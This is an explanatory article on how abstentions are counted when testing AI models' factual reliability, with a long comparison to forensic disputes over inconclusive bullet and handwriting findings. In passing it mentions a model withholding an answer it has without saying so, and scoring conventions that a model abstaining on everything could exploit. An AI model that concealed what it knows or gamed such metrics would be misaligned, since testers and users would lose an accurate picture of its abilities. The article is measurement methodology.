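# How to score abstentions when testing the honesty and reliability of AI systems

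## What an abstention is and which figures depend on it

An abstention is a response to a test question that doesn't answer it, whatever the reason. For example, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, abstains when it says it doesn't know, asks for missing details, declines on ethical grounds or returns an empty reply. Researchers measure how reliable and honest these models are by asking them hundreds or thousands of questions and counting the results, but it isn't obvious how to count an abstention. The tester can treat it as an error, a correct response or neither, and this choice can reverse which of two systems scores higher.

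### Test items and their three outcomes

A test item is a question paired with its ground truth, the true answer, which the tester knows and the system does not see. People write the ground truth, and they sometimes make mistakes. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a widely used set of 4,326 short factual questions. One trainer wrote each question and its answer, a second trainer answered it independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. A third trainer then answered 1,000 of the questions, and the researchers estimated from the mismatches that about 3% of the items were faulty.

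Wei and colleagues grade every reply as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", and several later tests use the same three grades. A reply graded "not attempted" is an abstention. A faulty answer key can cause a right answer to be graded "incorrect", but it doesn't change the grade for "I don't know".

Some tests also include questions that have no answer. The correct response to these is to abstain, so there are only two possible outcomes, abstained and wrong.

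### Why a system abstains

Abstentions with quite different causes fall into the same category. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on abstention in language models, sorts the causes under three headings: the query, the model and human values.

The survey's "model" heading covers cases where the model lacks knowledge. One example is a question about the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, about whom the model has little information. Another is an astrophysics problem that the model would probably get wrong.

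The query heading covers two causes that a tester will want to keep apart. Sometimes nobody could know the answer, as with the question of what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. At other times there is too little evidence, as when a user asks how many stamps the USSR produced in 1938 and supplies an encyclopedia page that lacks the figure. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing abstention, distinguishes the two by whether further details would make the question answerable. If a dog owner has a prescription of 5 mg of Prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, adding the dog's weight would make the question answerable, whereas no further details would do so for the question about 2050.

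The human-values heading covers cases where a model is unwilling to answer. These include requests that could endanger someone's safety or privacy, and questions that treat the model as a person, such as whether it can promise to keep a secret.

Wen and colleagues also formalize this framework. A designer supplies three functions, each returning a number from 0 to 1: a(x) for how answerable the query x is, c(x, y) for the model's confidence in its draft response y, and h for how well the query and response fit human values. The system abstains completely if any of the three is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise it abstains partially, by a rule the designer picks.

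The formula describes when a system ought to abstain, but a tester also needs to know why it abstained. A reply such as "I can't help with that" could equally reflect missing knowledge, thin evidence or unwillingness, and the system may even have the answer and withhold it without saying so. The choice of test items narrows the possible reasons somewhat. Every SimpleQA question has a single documented answer and needs no accompanying evidence, so an abstention there should come from missing knowledge, unwillingness or a mistaken belief that the question has no answer.

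Studies also differ in which reasons for not answering they count as abstention. Wen and colleagues include refusals on safety grounds, but Kirichenko and colleagues exclude them because they want to measure how models handle uncertainty. Abstention rates from different studies may therefore measure different things.

### The basic figures, and two systems that swap places

Suppose two systems take the same test of 100 questions, each with a known answer. System A answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. System B answers 50, gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 50.

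Let N be the number of questions, C the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers and U the number of abstentions, so that N = C + W + U.

| Figure | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (C + W) / N | 100% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | C / N | 60% | 45% |
| Accuracy when answering | C / (C + W) | 60% | 90% |
| Share of wrong answers | W / N | 40% | 5% |
| Accuracy with abstentions counted as correct | (C + U) / N | 60% | 95% |

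System A leads by 15 points on overall accuracy, but System B leads by 30 points on accuracy when answering, and by 35 if abstentions count as correct. All three figures come from the same replies and differ only in how they treat B's 50 abstentions.

Overall accuracy in effect treats an abstention as an error, since B would score the same 45% if it had guessed on those 50 questions and missed every time. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of seven models diagnosing 1,035 medical cases, openly counts explicit abstentions as incorrect in its main accuracy figure. It separately tracks how many lost diagnoses became wrong answers and how many became abstentions, which is sensible, because a doctor would want to know whether a model abstained or named the wrong disease.

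Accuracy when answering leaves out abstentions. Multiplying it by coverage gives overall accuracy, which for B is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. B's 90% does not by itself show that B knows more than A, because B may have skipped the harder questions. The figure is undefined for a system that answers nothing, since it would have 0 correct answers out of 0.

If abstentions count as correct, the score depends only on the share of wrong answers, because (C + U) / N is 100% minus W / N. A system that answers nothing therefore gets a perfect score.

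The spread looks even wider when the tester reports error rates. System A's error rate is 40% under all three conventions. System B's is 55% if the tester counts abstentions as errors, 10% if the tester leaves them out, and 5% if the tester counts them as correct.

A single combined score can be the same for two systems that a user would experience very differently. Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy when answering, which equals 2C / (N + C + W). This is 120/200 for System A and 90/150 for System B, so both score 60%.

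Real models also change rank depending on the measure. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of 2,104 factual questions that models must answer without searching the web. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored higher than GPT-5 on overall accuracy (57.0% to 55.7%) but lower on accuracy when answering (58.2% to 64.3%). The models differed only modestly in how often they abstained, with o3 abstaining on 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.3%.

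GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, is a more extreme example. It abstained on 67.6% of the questions and got 16.0% right. It ranked fourteenth of the fifteen models on overall accuracy and seventh on accuracy when answering. If the testers had counted abstentions as correct, it would have scored 83.6% and ranked first, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which actually got 76.4% of the questions right.

Models with the same overall accuracy can also differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which presents a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, reports an overall accuracy of 10.2% for both GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. GPT-5 Nano attempted 42.2% of the questions and Flash Lite 84.0%. Subtracting the correct answers shows that GPT-5 Nano answered 32.0% of all questions wrongly and Flash Lite 73.8%, more than twice as many. Overall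 accuracy should therefore be reported with at least coverage or the share of wrong answers. Readers can calculate all the other figures from overall accuracy and coverage.

Studies use different names for these figures. Wei and colleagues call accuracy when answering "correct given attempted", *The FACTS Leaderboard* calls it "attempted accuracy", and Wen and colleagues call it "reliable accuracy". The leaderboard also calls its abstention rate the "hedging rate", which can confuse readers because a reply can hedge and still give an answer.

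### How graders recognise an abstention

All of these figures require the replies to be sorted into three groups first. For large tests a program usually does the sorting, and the simplest program looks for set phrases. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared a phrase rule with a language-model grader. The rule counted a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contained wording such as "I don't know", "not sure" or "abstain", and otherwise searched the reply for the true answer. The grader was given the whole reply and the true answer. On 240 randomly chosen replies from small open models, the grader agreed with hand-checked labels 97.1% of the time and the phrase rule 83.8%.

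The phrase rule misses many abstentions because the model doesn't state them explicitly. Across the twelve model versions that Moon studied, the language-model grader judged about 20% of replies to be abstentions, and more than a third of those had no abstention phrase in the first sentence. A few had reached the length limit before giving an answer. For one family of models, Tulu 3, the phrase rule found almost no abstentions, while the language-model grader found 5 to 6%. The two methods almost always agreed about abstentions when the prompt told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". But that instruction also changes how often models abstain, so a tester who adds it to make grading more consistent is no longer measuring the original behaviour.

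Plain refusals are easy to classify, but replies that give part of an answer, or give a whole answer and then back away from it, are harder. Wei and colleagues mark a reply correct if it fully contains the true answer and contradicts no part of it. They mark it wrong if it contradicts the true answer anywhere, even in a hedged aside, and count every other reply as an abstention. For example, they mark a model wrong if it correctly names the Dutch footballer Wout Weghorst as a goalscorer but adds that it thinks van Dijk scored too, though it isn't sure.

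To find the replies that are hardest to grade consistently, Haas and colleagues ran the same language-model grader ten times on each reply and read those where its verdicts varied. They then tightened the grading instructions to stop a model from earning credit by listing guesses until one is right. A reply that offers several candidate answers must now commit to one, and the grader judges that one. If the reply never commits, it counts as an abstention.

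Their worked examples draw fine distinctions. When the question is what Barack Obama's children are called, "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" counts as correct, and "Malia." counts as wrong. A reply that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other child counts as an abstention, although it gives as much true information as "Malia."

Other replies look like abstentions but make a claim. The confusing cases that Haas and colleagues list include a question about how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department. The answer in the key is seven, but the model replied that the series never gives an exact number. If the key is right, that reply is a false statement about the series, and a grader that counts it as an abstention misses an error.

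Graders treat such cases differently. The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) count incomplete answers as incorrect, while the original SimpleQA definition would count them as abstentions as long as they contradict nothing. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has its grader ignore hedging and treat even a random guess as an attempt. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention more broadly, including replies that express uncertainty or caveats and replies that answer only part of the question, so they could well count the hedged "Malia and Sasha" above as an abstention. Their language-model grader matched human labels on 88% of replies, compared with 97.1% in Moon's sample. The broader definition probably accounts for some of the gap, though the two studies also used different questions and models.

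The evidence is against treating every hedged answer as an abstention. *Wrong with Confidence*, a 2026 study of errors and overconfidence in language models, found that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones, and that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Reclassifying hedged answers would therefore discard a fair number of correct ones and leave most of the errors unaffected.

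*The FACTS Leaderboard* adds a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where the grader cannot tell whether the reply matches the ground truth. It also averages three gradings of every reply, which makes the grading more consistent but does not settle how to count a partial answer.

The figures on which cautious systems do best depend most on how the grader separates abstentions from errors. Suppose 5 of System B's 50 abstentions are partial answers, and a stricter grader marks them wrong. B's overall accuracy stays at 45%, because neither abstentions nor wrong answers count as correct. But its accuracy when answering falls from 90% to 82% (45 out of 55), and the share of all questions it answers wrongly rises from 5% to 10%.

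Forensic scientists have also argued, since 2019, over how to score abstentions. An examiner who compares two fired bullets, for example, may report "inconclusive", meaning that the evidence supports neither "same source" nor "different source". When researchers test examiners on samples whose true source they know, they must decide whether to count "inconclusive" as an error, a correct response or neither, and this choice changes the published error rates by a large factor.

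## Whether an inconclusive finding is an error: the dispute in forensic science

### How the studies work and why courts ask for them

Firearms examiners compare bullets or cartridge cases from a crime scene with ones test-fired from a suspect's gun. An examiner first checks the features that all guns of one design share, such as the calibre. If those agree, the examiner uses a microscope to compare the fine marks that imperfections in an individual gun leave on the metal. The examiner reports an identification (the same gun fired both), an elimination (different guns fired them) or an inconclusive finding. Fingerprint and handwriting examiners use similar scales.

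In a real case nobody can check an examiner's answer because, as the legal psychologist Jeff Kukucka told the magazine Undark (2026), "we don't know what the true state of affairs is". Researchers who want to measure accuracy therefore fire the guns themselves, so that they know which bullets came from the same gun, and send sets of bullets to examiners who don't have that information. Researchers call these "black-box" studies because they record the examiners' conclusions but not their reasoning.

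US courts have had a reason to want such figures since 1993, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* made trial judges responsible for checking that scientific evidence is reliable. The Court told judges that they should ordinarily consider a technique's "known or potential rate of error". In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) recommended using black-box studies to establish the error rates of methods like firearms comparison. It also suggested leaving inconclusives out of the calculation (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024, *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*). Judges can restrict testimony that they find too weak. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) describes a case in which the government's expert would have identified the suspect's gun, but the judge allowed the expert to say at most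 that the gun "cannot be excluded".

### One set of bullets and three error rates

The FBI and Ames Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, ran one of the largest of these studies. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports the results for 173 volunteer examiners. In the bullet comparisons, each set contained one questioned bullet and two bullets from a single known gun. To make the task hard, the researchers used guns with consecutively made barrels, which can leave similar marks, and steel-jacketed bullets, which take marks poorly. The bullet results below exclude 73 sets that examiners called unsuitable or for which they recorded no single clear conclusion.

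| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| Different source | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |

Everyone agrees that the 20 identifications of bullets from different guns were errors, and so were the 41 eliminations of bullets from the same gun. The error rates depend on how the researcher treats the other 2,149 replies that weren't clearly correct.

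| Treatment of inconclusives | Error rate, different source | Error rate, same source |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in the denominator, not counted as errors | 20 / 2,842 = 0.7% | 41 / 1,405 = 2.9% |
| Left out | 20 / 981 = 2.0% | 41 / 1,117 = 3.7% |
| Counted as errors | 1,881 / 2,842 = 66.2% | 329 / 1,405 = 23.4% |

Monson and colleagues use the first method. Their headline false-positive rate for bullets is 0.66%, slightly below the raw 0.7% because they adjust for differences between examiners. The highest figure for different-source pairs, 94 times the lowest, is the share of those pairs that examiners failed to recognise as different-source. It isn't a false-positive rate in the usual sense, because an inconclusive finding doesn't link anyone's gun to a crime.

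Leaving inconclusives out can produce absurd results, even though it looks like a neutral compromise. Some laboratories don't let examiners eliminate a gun on the basis of fine marks alone, and Monson and colleagues report that this applied to 7% of their participants. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, reanalysed the bullet data and separated out the examiners who never made such an elimination. Those examiners had a false-positive rate of 0.4% with inconclusives in the denominator and 100% with them left out, because their only definite conclusions on different-source pairs were a few false identifications.

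Monson and colleagues suggest that the error rates they measured may be an upper bound for real cases, because evidence in casework is usually easier to compare. This would be more convincing if examiners used "inconclusive" equally often in both settings. Luby and Kadane point out that the volunteers probably knew that a low false-positive rate would help their profession, and may have been more cautious than usual. They may also have been less cautious, since a mistake in a study can't send anyone to prison. We can't tell from the false-positive rate alone which effect is larger.

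### Does the denominator treat inconclusives as correct?

Monson and colleagues say they don't regard inconclusives as errors. A published exchange about handwriting addressed whether their method treats inconclusives as correct. In a study by Hicklin's team, 86 examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers and wrongly concluded 114 times that one person had written both. The team reported a false-positive rate of 3.1% (114/3,713). Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that the team described inconclusives as "neither correct nor incorrect" but effectively counted them as correct by keeping them in the denominator. Excluding inconclusives gives a rate of 3.6% (114/3,166).

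In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered that they also report true-positive and true-negative rates, which don't count inconclusives as correct. The true-negative rate is the number of correct eliminations divided by the number of different-source comparisons.

Kukucka is right about the false-positive rate on its own. If an examiner replaces a correct elimination with an inconclusive, neither 114 nor 3,713 changes, so the examiner gets as much credit for the inconclusive as for the right answer. But the replacement also lowers the true-negative rate, so a reader who has both figures can see what happened. For the FBI and Ames bullets, the false-positive rate was 0.7% and the true-negative rate 33.8%, and the remaining 65.5% were inconclusive. Someone who saw only the 0.7% could easily be misled into concluding that examiners were right about the other 99.3%.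 The method is therefore defensible only when the court sees both rates.

The two methods give similar results for handwriting because inconclusives were fairly rare. The rate with inconclusives left out equals the rate with them included, divided by one minus the share of inconclusives. That share was about 15% for handwriting and 65% for bullets, so leaving inconclusives out raises the handwriting rate by about a sixth and almost triples the bullet rate.

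How to count hedged conclusions mattered more in the handwriting study. Kukucka also counted "probably the same writer" as an error when the writers were different, and calculated an error rate of 8.2%. Hicklin and colleagues said the correct rate under that method was 9.3%, but objected to merging conclusions that examiners deliberately keep separate.

### The argument that some inconclusives are errors

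The current dispute dates from 2019, when Dror and Langenburg criticised how fingerprint examiners use inconclusives. According to a summary by Swofford and colleagues, Dror and Langenburg argued that examiners shouldn't have this option when the prints contain enough information to decide, because it gives them an "easy way out". They wanted explicit criteria for when an examiner may choose it, and a second examiner to check the choice without knowing the first one's conclusion. The difficulty is that someone has to decide how much information is enough.

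Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, turned this criticism into a way of scoring tests. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each pair of samples contains information of a certain quality and quantity.
2. That information justifies one conclusion, which may be identification, elimination or inconclusive.
3. An examiner who reports a different conclusion has made an error.
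4. An inconclusive is therefore an error if the information was good enough for a definite answer, and a definite answer is an error if it wasn't.

Their first argument is that if some examiners identify a pair and others call it inconclusive, at least some of them must be mistaken. They also point out that under the usual scoring, an examiner could answer "inconclusive" every time and have no errors. To find out which conclusion the information justifies, they propose asking a panel of independent experts or taking the majority view of the examiners in the study.

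The most serious objection is that this method can mark a true answer wrong. Suppose two bullets came from the same gun, the panel calls them inconclusive, and one examiner concludes that they came from the same gun. The examiner is right, but the method counts the answer as an error. Weller and Morris raised this problem soon after the proposal appeared, and Dror and Scurich replied that it was "irrelevant" whether the conclusion was factually correct, because the issue was whether the examiner had a justified basis for it. This reply has some merit, since a lucky guess is not good forensic work. But the panel can't tell whether the examiner guessed or saw something the panel missed.

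Monson and colleagues cite a study of palm prints that shows how scoring by consensus could go wrong. In 45 instances an examiner made an identification where the consensus was exclusion (the fingerprint term for elimination), and the consensus was wrong in 36 of them. Such errors were rare among the thousands of comparisons, but scoring by consensus would penalise the examiner who was right. Consensus can also be hard to reach. In another study they cite, 13 firearms examiners agreed unanimously on only 7 of 20 comparisons.

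Dorfman and Valliant (2022) tried to avoid relying on opinion. As Swofford and colleagues describe it, their ideal scheme would measure the similarity of the marks and use a statistical algorithm to decide whether an inconclusive was an error. Until such a scheme exists, they recommend testing examiners blind and treating inconclusives as *potential* errors. For the different-source bullets, this would put the error rate somewhere between 0.7% and 66.2%, a range that reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to help a judge much.

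Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, doubt that an algorithm would remove the problem. An algorithm would be consistent, but people would still have to choose its similarity measure and cut-offs, and it could still mark a factually correct conclusion as wrong.

### The argument that an inconclusive cannot be false

Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021), in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle*, reject the idea of an erroneous inconclusive altogether. Their argument starts from a narrower definition of error:

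1. An error is an assertion that conflicts with ground truth.
2. Ground truth has only two possible states here, because two bullets either came from the same gun or did not.
3. An examiner who reports "inconclusive" asserts neither.
4. The report therefore can't conflict with ground truth, and calling it an error is a contradiction in terms.

On this view, Dror and Scurich confuse the source of a bullet with what people can find out about it. "Inconclusive" describes an examiner's response, and adding it to the answer key as a third kind of bullet pair is like adding a third category to "pregnant" and "not pregnant" because a test gave an unclear result.

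Biedermann and Kotsoglou also explain disagreement between examiners differently. The marks on a bullet can make one source more probable than another, but the choice of what to report also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Two examiners could therefore agree completely about the marks and still report different conclusions because one is less assertive. An earlier paper, *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?*, argues that an inconclusive can be defined as precisely as an identification, contrary to Dror and Langenburg's complaint that the category is "broad and imprecise".

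Arkes and Koehler (2021) reach the same conclusion with a slightly different argument. According to Swofford and colleagues, Arkes and Koehler hold that no ground truth applies to an inconclusive finding, which is a statement that the evidence is insufficient. They analyse inconclusive findings with signal detection theory, in which an examiner has one cut-off for identifying and another for eliminating.

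This version is more vulnerable to Dror and Scurich's argument, because a statement that the evidence is insufficient would seem to be false if the evidence was sufficient. This version is also closer to the official definitions. The US Department of Justice defines an inconclusive fingerprint comparison as a conclusion that there is "insufficient quantity and/or clarity" of matching features. So an examiner who reports one seems to be making a claim about the evidence, though not about who left the print.

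The better defence, which Biedermann makes in *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?* (2026), is that there is no ground truth for whether the evidence was sufficient to reach a conclusion. Calling an inconclusive a potential error assumes that the examiner should have given some other answer, and this requires a value judgement about which answer was desirable. The researchers who fired the guns know the source of every bullet, but they can't infer from that how much an examiner should have been able to see.

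Even if this argument succeeds, it settles only the use of the word "error". A defendant whose gun did not fire the bullet would much rather have an elimination than an inconclusive, and a court that hears only the 0.7% figure doesn't learn how often examiners fail to provide one. Biedermann and Kotsoglou accept that overuse of inconclusives can distort error rates, and that examiners may use them more in tests than in casework. They propose monitoring how often each examiner reports them, and add that an examiner who never reached a conclusion would soon be out of business. That may well be true, but it would do little to prevent moderate overuse. According to Luby and Kadane, some of the examiners in the bullet study reported inconclusives more than 90% of the time.

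### Different error rates for different questions

In *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2021) ask what purpose the error rate serves. (AFTE is the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, whose scale most North American examiners use.) They compare the three treatments in the table above with a fourth, which counts an inconclusive as an elimination. On the bullet data, the fourth treatment leaves the false-positive rate at 0.7% but raises the false-negative rate from 2.9% to 23.4%, because all 288 inconclusives on same-source pairs become missed identifications.

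They recommend reporting separate error rates for examiners and for the examination process. A laboratory assessing an examiner shouldn't count inconclusives as errors, since the profession's rules allow them. A court that wants to know how often the whole process gives the right answer should count them, because an inconclusive leaves it without an answer, whether the examiner was too cautious or the bullet was too poorly marked. On this account, 0.7% can be the right error rate for examiners and 66.2% the right rate for the process, but a court could mistake the first for the second.

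For use in court, they also suggest asking what share of identifications are wrong, which avoids having to decide what an inconclusive is. In the bullet study, 20 of 1,096 identifications were wrong, or 1.8%. Swofford and colleagues object that this rate depends on the mix of pairs the researchers chose. About a third of the bullet pairs came from the same gun. If only a tenth had, and the examiners had performed as before, 7.6% of their identifications would have been wrong.

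Luby and Kadane instead try to estimate how many inconclusives come from the examiners and how many from the items. They illustrate this with two imaginary studies in which a quarter of all responses are inconclusive. In one, two of the eight examiners call every item inconclusive and the others never do, so the inconclusives come from the examiners. In the other, all the examiners call the same item inconclusive and reach a conclusion on the other three, so the inconclusives come from that item.

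Real studies fall in between. Luby and Kadane therefore divide the variance in the inconclusive rate between examiners by the sum of that variance and the variance between items. The result is 15.5% for different-source fingerprints. For different-source bullets, among examiners who made at least some eliminations from fine marks, it is 74%, or 87% in a statistical model that accounts for examiners having seen different sets. Counting 87% of these examiners' inconclusives on different-source bullets as failures gives a failure rate of about 51%, compared with an error rate of 0.8% by the usual method.

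This is the best evidence that whether a bullet comparison is called inconclusive often depends on the examiner. It doesn't show whether the examiners who abstain are too cautious or the ones who answer are too bold, and some of the differences between them probably reflect laboratory rules. Biedermann welcomes the analysis but worries that it lets in the idea of an erroneous inconclusive by a "back door", and asks what a court should do with a failure rate as well as an error rate.

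### Publishing every outcome

Guyll et al. and Swofford et al. agree that an inconclusive is neither correct nor incorrect. They conclude that researchers should stop trying to fit inconclusives into an error rate and instead publish how often each conclusion occurred for each ground truth, as in the table of bullet results above. Readers can calculate any of the disputed rates from such a table but can't reconstruct it from a pair of error rates.

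Swofford and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) use invented methods to show what error rates leave out. Method 1 calls every pair inconclusive. Method 2 identifies every same-source pair and eliminates every different-source pair. Neither makes a false identification or a false elimination, so both have error rates of zero, although Method 1 is useless and Method 2 is perfect.

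Methods 3 and 4 are a subtler example:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 3, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Method 3, different source | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Method 4, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Method 4, different source | 1% | 10% | 89% |

With inconclusives in the denominator, both methods have a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 1%. But their inconclusives mean very different things. Guyll and colleagues measure this with a likelihood ratio, which for an inconclusive is

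LR = P(inconclusive | same source) / P(inconclusive | different source).

If the ratio is 1, an inconclusive is equally common for both kinds of pair and is not evidence about the source. A ratio below 1 favours different sources, and a ratio above 1 favours the same source. The ratio is 10/40 = 0.25 for Method 3 and 40/10 = 4 for Method 4. Multiplying the odds of a common source before the examiner's report by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the odds were even beforehand, an inconclusive from Method 3 lowers the probability of a common source from 50% to 20%, and one from Method 4 raises it to 80%.

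In practice, inconclusives also carry information. NIST's lexicon defines *inconclusive (INC)*, in an entry taken from a fingerprint standard, as a conclusion that the data don't support one proposition more than the other. If inconclusives fit this definition on average, their likelihood ratio would be close to 1. In the FBI and Ames bullet data, examiners reported them for 20.5% of same-source pairs and 65.5% of different-source pairs, a ratio of 0.31. If the probability that two bullets came from the same gun was 50% beforehand, an inconclusive would lower it to about 24%.

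The AFTE scale divides inconclusives into three grades. When examiners reported some agreement between the fine marks, but not enough for an identification, the likelihood ratio was 0.96, so the finding was almost no evidence either way. When they reported disagreement that fell short of an elimination, the ratio was 0.10, compared with 0.09 for a full elimination. In this study, the most negative grade of inconclusive was therefore nearly as strong evidence of different guns as an elimination.

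Whether inconclusives favour a same-source or a different-source conclusion can depend on the discipline. Luby and Kadane analysed a large fingerprint study, grouping prints that examiners judged unusable with the inconclusives, and found these responses 2.2 times as likely for same-source pairs as for different-source pairs. The strength of the evidence can also vary with the gun. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, 228 examiners compared cartridge cases from two models. The counts give a likelihood ratio for inconclusives of 0.31 on the Beretta and 0.02 on the Hi-Point, though the second figure rests on only three same-source inconclusives. Because inconclusives in their data favoured innocence, Guyll and colleagues want prosecutors to disclose them to the defence.

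Even a full table has the weakness that it pools the examiners. In the bullet study, some examiners never gave an inconclusive on a same-source pair, and some gave one on every different-source pair. An inconclusive from an examiner who did both would amount to an elimination, while one from an examiner who gave it every time would mean nothing. The ratio of 0.31 averages over these differences, but a court normally hears from only one examiner. Swofford and colleagues therefore also want figures on how often examiners agree with each other. They consider separately whether an inconclusive was "appropriate", meaning that the examiner followed the method's rules.

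Some critics would rather abolish the inconclusive category. Biedermann argues that the dispute exists only because the profession accepted a three-way scale. He favours an alternative proposed by Morrison (2022), in *A plague on both your houses*, and by others. Examiners would report on a continuous scale how strongly the marks support one source over the other, and would never declare a match. The problem would then be how to score degrees of support instead of inconclusives.

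### What carries over to tests of AI systems

The same arithmetic applies to AI tests, and so does Kukucka's objection. A report that gives only the share of all questions a model answered wrongly in effect counts abstentions as correct, so it should also give overall accuracy.

The two-row table fits only some AI tests. It works when a model has to decide whether a claim is true or whether code contains a security flaw, because there are two possible correct answers and the model may abstain more often when one of them is correct. If a model abstains mostly on flawed code, its abstentions are a warning of a possible flaw, and an evaluator should report them separately for flawed and sound code.

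Most questions put to language models are not two-way comparisons. A question about who won a prize in 1987 has many possible wrong answers, and no opposite answer for an abstention to favour. All outcomes can then be recorded in a single row of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Guessing is also less likely to succeed, since a random guess is right half the time in a two-way comparison but almost never names the right winner.

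Testers can still group the questions in other ways, such as by whether they have an answer. Some of the datasets that Kirichenko and colleagues collected contain both kinds. Suppose a model abstains on 60% of the unanswerable questions and 20% of the answerable ones. Its abstentions have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the question being unanswerable. A second model that abstains on 60% of both groups does equally well on the unanswerable questions, but its ratio is 1, so its abstentions are no evidence of whether a question has an answer.

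Luby and Kadane's method should be easier to apply to AI systems than to people. Most of the firearms examiners compared only 15 or 30 sets of bullets, and different examiners saw different sets. A tester can give every question to every model, and can then see whether nearly all the models abstain on the same questions or one model abstains on questions that the rest answer. An examiner whose laboratory rules forbid reporting an elimination resembles a model whose developer has trained it to decline certain topics, and in both cases counting the abstentions as ignorance would be a mistake.

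Biedermann and Kotsoglou's argument applies only partly to AI tests. Every bullet came from some gun, so "inconclusive" can never be the true answer about its source. But an AI test can include questions that have no answer, and for those the correct entry in the answer key is "abstain." Abstentions can then be scored as correct and definite answers as errors, much as Dror and Scurich wanted, without a panel vote. For questions that do have an answer, the key contains only that answer, so the tester still needs another standard to judge whether the model was right to abstain.

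## When an abstention is warranted

Swofford and colleagues offer a way to criticise an inconclusive finding without calling it false. They call a result *correct* if it matches ground truth, and *appropriate* if the examiner reached it by following the method's procedures, including any criteria for a definite conclusion.

Suppose a fingerprint method allows an identification only when the examiner finds at least twelve matching features. If the examiner finds nine, the appropriate result is "inconclusive", even if both prints came from the same finger. If the examiner finds fifteen, the appropriate result is an identification, even if it later proves false. Following the method matters because researchers measured its error rates on examiners who followed it, so a court can't use those rates to judge an examiner who didn't.

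The distinction works only if the method has explicit criteria. Firearms examiners look for "sufficient agreement" between marks, which nobody has defined in measurable terms, and language models usually answer factual questions without any written criteria. The tester therefore has to choose a standard. There are three plausible ones:

- **Evidence standard:** an abstention is warranted if nobody could have answered from the evidence supplied.
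- **Peer standard:** an abstention is warranted if competent peers also abstained.
- **Own-chance standard:** an abstention is warranted if this particular system was too unlikely to be correct.

These criteria often agree, but they differ in harder cases. If a page omits the number of stamps the USSR produced in 1938, nobody can find it there, so competent peers would abstain too, and a model that guessed would probably be wrong.

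### A firearms test in which nothing matched

In 2023 Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), a company that sells proficiency tests to forensic laboratories, sent examiners a set of bullets that contained no matches (test 23-5262). *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) uses the results to criticise how the profession tests itself.

About 280 examiners compared four questioned bullets with bullets from a known pistol. Items 2, 3 and 5 came from a second pistol of the same model. Item 4 came from a different type of pistol, whose barrel leaves visibly different marks, so it should have been easy to eliminate. The rates below are based on counts reported by AFTE (2024), whose committee investigated the errors.

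| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | False-positive rate | Rate without inconclusives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 2 | 57 | 135 | 88 | 20.4% | 39.3% |
| Item 3 | 51 | 137 | 92 | 18.2% | 35.7% |
| Item 5 | 53 | 135 | 92 | 18.9% | 36.6% |
| Items 2, 3 and 5 together | 161 | 407 | 272 | 19.2% | 37.2% |
| Item 4 | 1 | 3 | 275 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Every identification in the table is false. Scurich and Albright write that leaving out inconclusives would raise the false-positive rate to "as high as 35%", but their own table gives a higher figure for each of the three harder items.

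CTS scored both "elimination" and "inconclusive" as correct, the first because it matched ground truth and the second because it was the consensus. It decided to accept both before the test, after three laboratories had tried out the kits. Under this scoring, 81% of the replies on the harder items were correct, compared with 32% under ground truth alone.

The evidence standard can't be applied to the 407 inconclusives as a group, because the examiners didn't all receive the same evidence. One member of AFTE's committee bought two kits and judged that the bullets in only one had marks clear enough for a definite conclusion. Each kit would need its own answer key, and it isn't clear who should write it. Differences between kits are unlikely to explain all the disagreement, though. Scurich and Albright cite a study in which Law and Morris gave examiners almost exact plastic copies of the same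 cartridge cases, and the examiners' conclusions still varied considerably.

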